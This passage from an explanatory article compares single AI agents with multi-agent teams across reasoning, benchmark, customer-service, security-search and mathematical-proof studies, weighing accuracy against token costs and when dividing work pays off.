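The guarantee holds only for a reader that makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook facts in long texts, get distracted by irrelevant ones and attend more to some positions than others. Tran and Kiela represent this with a degraded context, *C̃*, in which some facts are missing, altered or buried. By the theorem, *C* still contains at least as much information as *M*, but *C̃* may contain less. If the single agent has read 300 pages and missed the sentence about the Japanese companies, it has 0 bits, while a subagent that read only the relevant 20 pages can still send 1 bit. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that a single agent's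 lead will shrink as its context gets longer or noisier, and that a well-designed team may sometimes overtake it.

Open-ended research also violates another assumption, that the team and the single agent start from the same material. If three subagents open 60 pages and a single agent stops after 20, the subagents' messages describe pages that the single agent never read. The inequality then compares the team with a hypothetical agent that has read all 60. It is a good argument against splitting up material that one agent already has, which hurt the pairs so much in the maze puzzles, but it doesn't rule out sending several agents to look for more.

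### Reasoning with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require combining several facts. They gave each arrangement the same number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. The single agent answered in one call. In the main team, a planner divided the question into steps, workers carried out the steps in order with equal shares of the thinking tokens, and another call combined their results. The table shows accuracy averaged over two sets of questions and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

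| Arrangement | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Planner, then workers in order | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Separate subtasks in parallel | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Different roles in parallel | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, most of the teams did much better than the single call, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning in any arrangement. They report that at every larger budget the single call was either the best or statistically level with the best. They treated two results as level if their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped. This test is lenient, because two results can really differ even when their intervals overlap. The safer conclusion from the 500-token column is that a single call does no worse than the teams, rather than that it does better.

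Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on one set of questions. With a limit of 500 tokens, it scored 60 per cent in a single call and 66 per cent both in a debate and with a planner. The teams may have used more compute, though, because Gemini's visible reasoning in a single call stopped well short of the limit, while a team made several calls and produced more of it. A developer who wants to match compute has to measure how much each system used, not just set the same limit.

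These systems reasoned about questions but didn't act in an environment, and a single model call isn't an agent running in a loop. The experiment is good evidence about dividing up a chain of reasoning, but much weaker evidence about dividing up a search.

Repeated sampling is another cheap alternative to a team. Yang and Shi summarise a 2026 comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues, which tested automatically designed teams against the most common answer from one model asked five times. The teams mostly did worse, except on a set of hard mathematics questions, and they cost up to ten times as much.

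### From 80.8 per cent better to 70 per cent worse

Kim and colleagues compared teams and single agents on tasks that do require acting and reading the results. They ran a single agent and the four topologies on six benchmarks with up to nine models, which made 260 configurations. The average over all of them was a change of −0.3 per cent, but that average hides enormous differences between tasks:

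| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding facts across websites (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | −14.9% |
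| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, the centralised team scored 63.1 per cent, 28 percentage points higher than the single agent. In crafting, independent agents scored 17.0 per cent, 40 points lower than the single agent.

Kim and colleagues' traces suggest why the two tasks came out so differently. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall (six blocks in a two-by-three pattern), move the blocks into place and craft the wall. A centralised team split the same task into three assignments. One agent researched the recipe, although looking it up takes a single step. Another checked the inventory, although every agent could already see it. The third crafted the wall, which was the only necessary assignment.

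A question about a merger is easier to divide among agents. One agent read regulatory news, another went through company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. None needed the others' results to start. The single agent did the same searches one after another and looked less deeply into each.

A team that checks its inventory twice can still build the wall, so the crafting example explains wasted effort better than failure. Kim and colleagues argue that teams used part of a fixed budget on coordination, which left less for keeping track of the steps. But it isn't clear that the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues report matching total steps and reasoning tokens (an average of 4,800 per attempt), yet their settings allow a single agent 10 steps and the subagents of a centralised team up to 3 × 5 × 3 = 45. They also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents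 and 21.5 for centralised teams. Since the two succeeded almost equally often, the centralised teams would have used about three times as many tokens. The matching may have covered only reasoning tokens, not the messages and tool results that agents had to read.

If teams did use more tokens than single agents, their losses in crafting are stronger evidence against teams, and a shortage of tokens is a weaker explanation for those losses. Some of the gain in financial analysis might then be due to the extra tokens.

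Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1. Financial analysis scored 0.407 and crafting 0.419, so complexity alone can't explain why teams did well on financial analysis and badly on crafting. Whether parts of the task can be done separately seems to matter more. The score couldn't have shown whether complexity makes teams do worse, because one of its three components is how much teams had struggled on that benchmark.

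### The 45 per cent rule

This study's most quoted practical conclusion is that adding agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is plausible because an agent that already succeeds 90 per cent of the time leaves a team only ten percentage points to gain, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

The number comes from an equation with 19 predictors that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations. Two of the terms determine the threshold. If *z* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

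0.040 − 0.236*z*

The effect is zero when *z* is 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45 per cent. It is positive at lower scores and negative at higher ones.

The 95 per cent interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the coefficient could easily be zero (*p* = 0.487). Even if the other coefficient were exactly right, the crossing could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

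The second coefficient's *p*-value of 0.004 overstates the evidence, because it treats the 260 configurations as independent. They share six benchmarks, so anything peculiar to one benchmark affects at least 40 results at once. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the *p*-value rose to 0.105. They still call the saturation effect their most robust finding, because the term for the single agent's score remained significant. But that term is positive, which means that systems of every kind do better on tasks where a single agent scores higher. This would be true even if teams kept their advantage however well a single agent did.

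The rule also passed some checks. The fitted equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations not used to fit it, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. On the software and command-line benchmarks, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But those samples were small, at 20 tasks, and the comparison was between one agent and the best of four teams. This favours the teams, because the best of four uncertain results is partly due to luck.

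Tests on newer models gave mixed results. Kim and colleagues tried GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus. The two Gemini models scored 36 and 34 per cent alone, and their best teams reached 50 and 48. GPT-5.2 scored 45 per cent alone, which is at the threshold, and its best team reached only 48, a small gain as the rule predicts. But the equation predicted that the hybrid team would be the best arrangement for all three models, and it was not the best for any of them.

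The rule is even less useful for choosing which team to build. Single agents averaged 34 per cent on the command-line tasks, well below the threshold, but the centralised team did a fifth worse. On the office tasks, single agents averaged 63 per cent, and the decentralised team did slightly better.

### A preregistered test with customers

Yang and Shi (October 2026) tested the rule on customer service, which it hadn't covered. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance and kept a public record of later changes. The study used about 7,950 conversations on the airline, shop and telephone-support tasks of τ²-bench, with a language model playing the customer.

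The team was centralised. An orchestrator planned the work and was the only agent that talked to the customer, a database agent was the only one that could use tools, and a policy adviser answered questions about the company's rules. In each comparison, every agent in the team ran on the same model as the single agent. The six models were fairly small versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5, two from each family.

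To match the budgets, Yang and Shi counted only the tokens that the agents wrote, including their hidden reasoning. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, mostly repeated instructions and conversation. Under a limit on total tokens, most of the team's budget would have gone to giving several agents the same text. To set the limit, Yang and Shi first ran the single agent without one and found the number of written tokens that three-quarters of its conversations stayed within. The team's agents shared four times that number, which was about 205,000 tokens per conversation for GPT-5 nano on the airline tasks.

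They also avoided a statistical trap. Suppose a team and a single agent both have a true success rate of 50 per cent on every task set, so that the team never helps or hurts. By luck, the single agent scores 60 per cent on one set and 40 on another, while the team scores 50 on both. The team seems to lose 10 points where the single agent is strong and gain 10 where it is weak. Plotting a team's gain against the single agent's score on the same tasks produces this downward slope automatically. Yang and Shi show that the measured slope tends towards

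λβ − (1 − λ)

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences. If λ is 0.8 and the true slope is zero, the measured slope is −0.2. To avoid this, Yang and Shi judged each model's ability by its scores in the other two kinds of customer service. The same effect could have contributed to the 45 per cent rule, since the single agents' scores appear in Kim and colleagues' equation both as a predictor and among the results to be predicted.

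Thirteen combinations of model and task passed the checks that the software had worked properly. The team did worse than the single agent in twelve of them and tied in the other. Over the twelve combinations in the main analysis, the average loss was 28 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 44. Some of the results were:

| Model and task | One agent | Team | Team conversations that ran out of budget |
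|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5 nano, telephone support | 32.7% | 19.3% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telephone support | 34.0% | 12.0% | 45% |
| GPT-5 mini, telephone support | 77.3% | 66.0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, telephone support | 91.3% | 10.7% | 68% |

The second and third rows test the rule most clearly. The single agents scored well below 45 per cent, so under the rule a team should have helped, but the teams scored 13 and 22 points lower. The first row shows the tie, which depended on which model played the customer.

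Running out of tokens explains part of the team's poorer performance. But in telephone support, only a third of the Gemini 3 Flash conversations that finished within the token budget succeeded. When Yang and Shi removed the limit for the combinations at or below 45 per cent, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. Dividing the work was also meant to prevent wrongful changes to the database, such as refunds that the rules forbid, but it didn't measurably reduce them.

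But the team had a serious flaw, because the orchestrator never saw the tool descriptions, which only the database agent had. It ordered changes without knowing the tools' names or what inputs they required. Of 2,744 such orders, the database agent carried out a quarter exactly as written. It corrected the tool's name in 13 per cent of cases and the names of the inputs in 19 per cent, and it refused or diverted 41 per cent. Yang and Shi had planned to make a repair and rerun the experiment if fewer than 90 per cent of orders went through unchanged. They wrote the repair and tried it on a few tasks, where 13 of 18 orders went through, but they didn't repeat the experiment.

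They treat the lost orders as part of the overhead of dividing the work, which is only partly fair, because a developer can easily show an orchestrator the list of tools. The experiment is strong evidence against this team but much weaker evidence against centralised teams in general. It also can't show whether the benefit of a team falls as models get better. The estimated slope was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.68, so a steep decline and no decline are both possible.

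A team of agents is unlikely to gain much in a conversation with one customer, because most steps have to wait for the customer's next answer and little can be done in parallel. The team also needed at least two model calls for each turn in which it used a tool, while the single agent needed one.

### Forty-five agents look for security flaws

Searching for security flaws was a task much better suited to a team, and the agents that did this in 15 open-source projects had a shared forum. Anthropic compared them with its usual method, in which independent agents each examine an assigned part of the code. Agents in the team reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

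| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 310,000 |
| Team of 45 agents | 266 | 27 million | 102,000 |

The team found nearly thirteen times as many flaws with about four times the tokens. Much of that advantage came from its wider search. Anthropic had directed the independent agents to each project's core code, while the team could search anywhere and found roughly half its flaws outside that code. Counting only flaws in the core code, the team used about 200,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic considers this comparable to the independent agents' figure. The independent agents found only 21 flaws, which is too few to show whether the two figures differ. If chance alone affected that count, their true average could be anywhere from about 200,000 to 500,000 tokens per flaw.

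The experiment may show that the agents were good at choosing where to search, but testing that would require comparing them with independent agents that had the same freedom and the same 27 million tokens. It doesn't show that talking to each other made the agents more efficient at the same search.

The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Someone trying to secure a program would therefore do well to use both. The choice of model also made a large difference, since a team of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws.

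### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most striking success of a team so far is in mathematics. In September 2026, agents at OpenAI proved that, according to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a fluid that starts out smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years and was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 agents had found the result and that a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, confirmed it.

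According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided the agents into groups of different sizes. Agents could send messages within their own group, run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. The groups did not all receive the same version of the problem, so some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth while others tried to prove that it can break down.

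OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to gather the most useful ideas from every group and put them into new prompts. The group that succeeded had received such guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

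Agents could talk freely within their group, but ideas passed between groups through a central step that people controlled. People also chose the problems and decided where to send more agents, so the agents didn't organise the work alone.

The agents in the Navier–Stokes effort sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they worked for long stretches between messages. This scale also makes a comparison with a single agent impractical. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need 41 years to write that much, and the text would fill a one-million-token context window 130,000 times.

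A more useful comparison would be with 10,000 agents working separately with the same model and the same number of tokens, but OpenAI reports no such run. The model was also new, more capable than GPT-6 Astra and still improving, and OpenAI switched the agents to a better version partway through. The proof therefore shows that a very large team can do extremely difficult work, but not how much of the success came from the messages, the guidance, the model or the number of attempts.

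Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns that teams of different sizes took. The curve rises from about 7 turns for one agent to a predicted 157 for ten. From this they inferred a hard limit of three or four agents, beyond which each agent has too little budget left to reason well. The limit applies to teams that share a fixed budget, so a company that gives every additional agent its own tokens can use far more agents, provided the result is worth the money.

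### Which tasks favour a team

A team suits a task whose parts can proceed for a long time without each other's results. For example, one agent can read company filings while another reads regulatory news, and two agents can look for security flaws in two unrelated programs. Crafting an item from a recipe is less suitable, because the crafting can't start until the recipe is known. Anthropic advised against teams where all the agents need the same context or depend on each other heavily, and in 2025 it put most programming in that category. In a market survey, one agent can study European companies while another studies Asian ones, but they first have to agree on which companies count as part of the market. A single agent could decide that before the work is divided.

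The amount of material also matters. If all the relevant material fits comfortably into one context window, Tran and Kiela's argument applies almost entirely, and dividing the material mostly creates more chances to lose information. If the material is several times larger than the window, a single agent has to discard or summarise some of it, so it loses the advantage of seeing everything.

Large teams benefit most when answers are easy to check. Lean can check a mathematical proof automatically, so one correct proof in 10,000 attempts is enough, though the 9,999 failures still cost money. If the agents wrote 10,000 market surveys instead, the reader would have to work out which one to trust.

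The number of tools is a less certain guide to whether a team will do better. Kim and colleagues concluded that teams are less efficient on tasks with many tools, but the *p*-value for this effect rose from 0.002 to 0.205 when they accounted for the small number of benchmarks. The office tasks had the most tools, 16, and were among the few on which a team did slightly better than one agent.

Speed can justify a team even if its answers are no better than a single agent's. Anthropic cut the time for complex research requests by up to 90 per cent by having the lead agent run three to five subagents in parallel and letting each subagent use several tools at once. A single agent can also use several tools at once, so part of that saving doesn't require a team. The rest is limited by the share of the work that must be done in sequence (Amdahl's law).

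The price then decides whether a possible gain is worth having. If *p* is the chance of success, *c* the cost of a run and *V* the value of a successful result, a team is worth more than one agent when

(*p*(team) − *p*(one)) × *V* > *c*(team) − *c*(one)

Suppose a single-agent run costs $1 and a team run costs $3.75, in line with Anthropic's token figures. If the team raises the success rate from 40 to 76 per cent, the extra cost is justified when a good result is worth more than about $7.60 ($2.75 / 0.36). On Yang and Shi's airline tasks, a GPT-5 nano team used 2.9 times as many tokens as a single agent and gained 2.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if that gain were real, a solved request would have to be worth about 70 times the cost of a single-agent run to justify using the team.

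The same calculation should include a single agent that spends the team's whole budget on longer work, several attempts or a better model. Developers can also save money by using a cheaper model for some of the team's agents. Anthropic gave the stronger model to the lead agent, but in Kim and colleagues' results on BrowseComp-Plus, teams scored higher when the subagents had it. With one strong and one weak Claude model, the team scored 42 per cent when the subagents had the stronger model and 37 per cent when the lead agent did. Pairs of GPT-5 models and pairs of Gemini models showed the same pattern, with differences of 2 and 5 points. None of these differences is large enough to be conclusive on 100 tasks, so a developer would have to try both arrangements.
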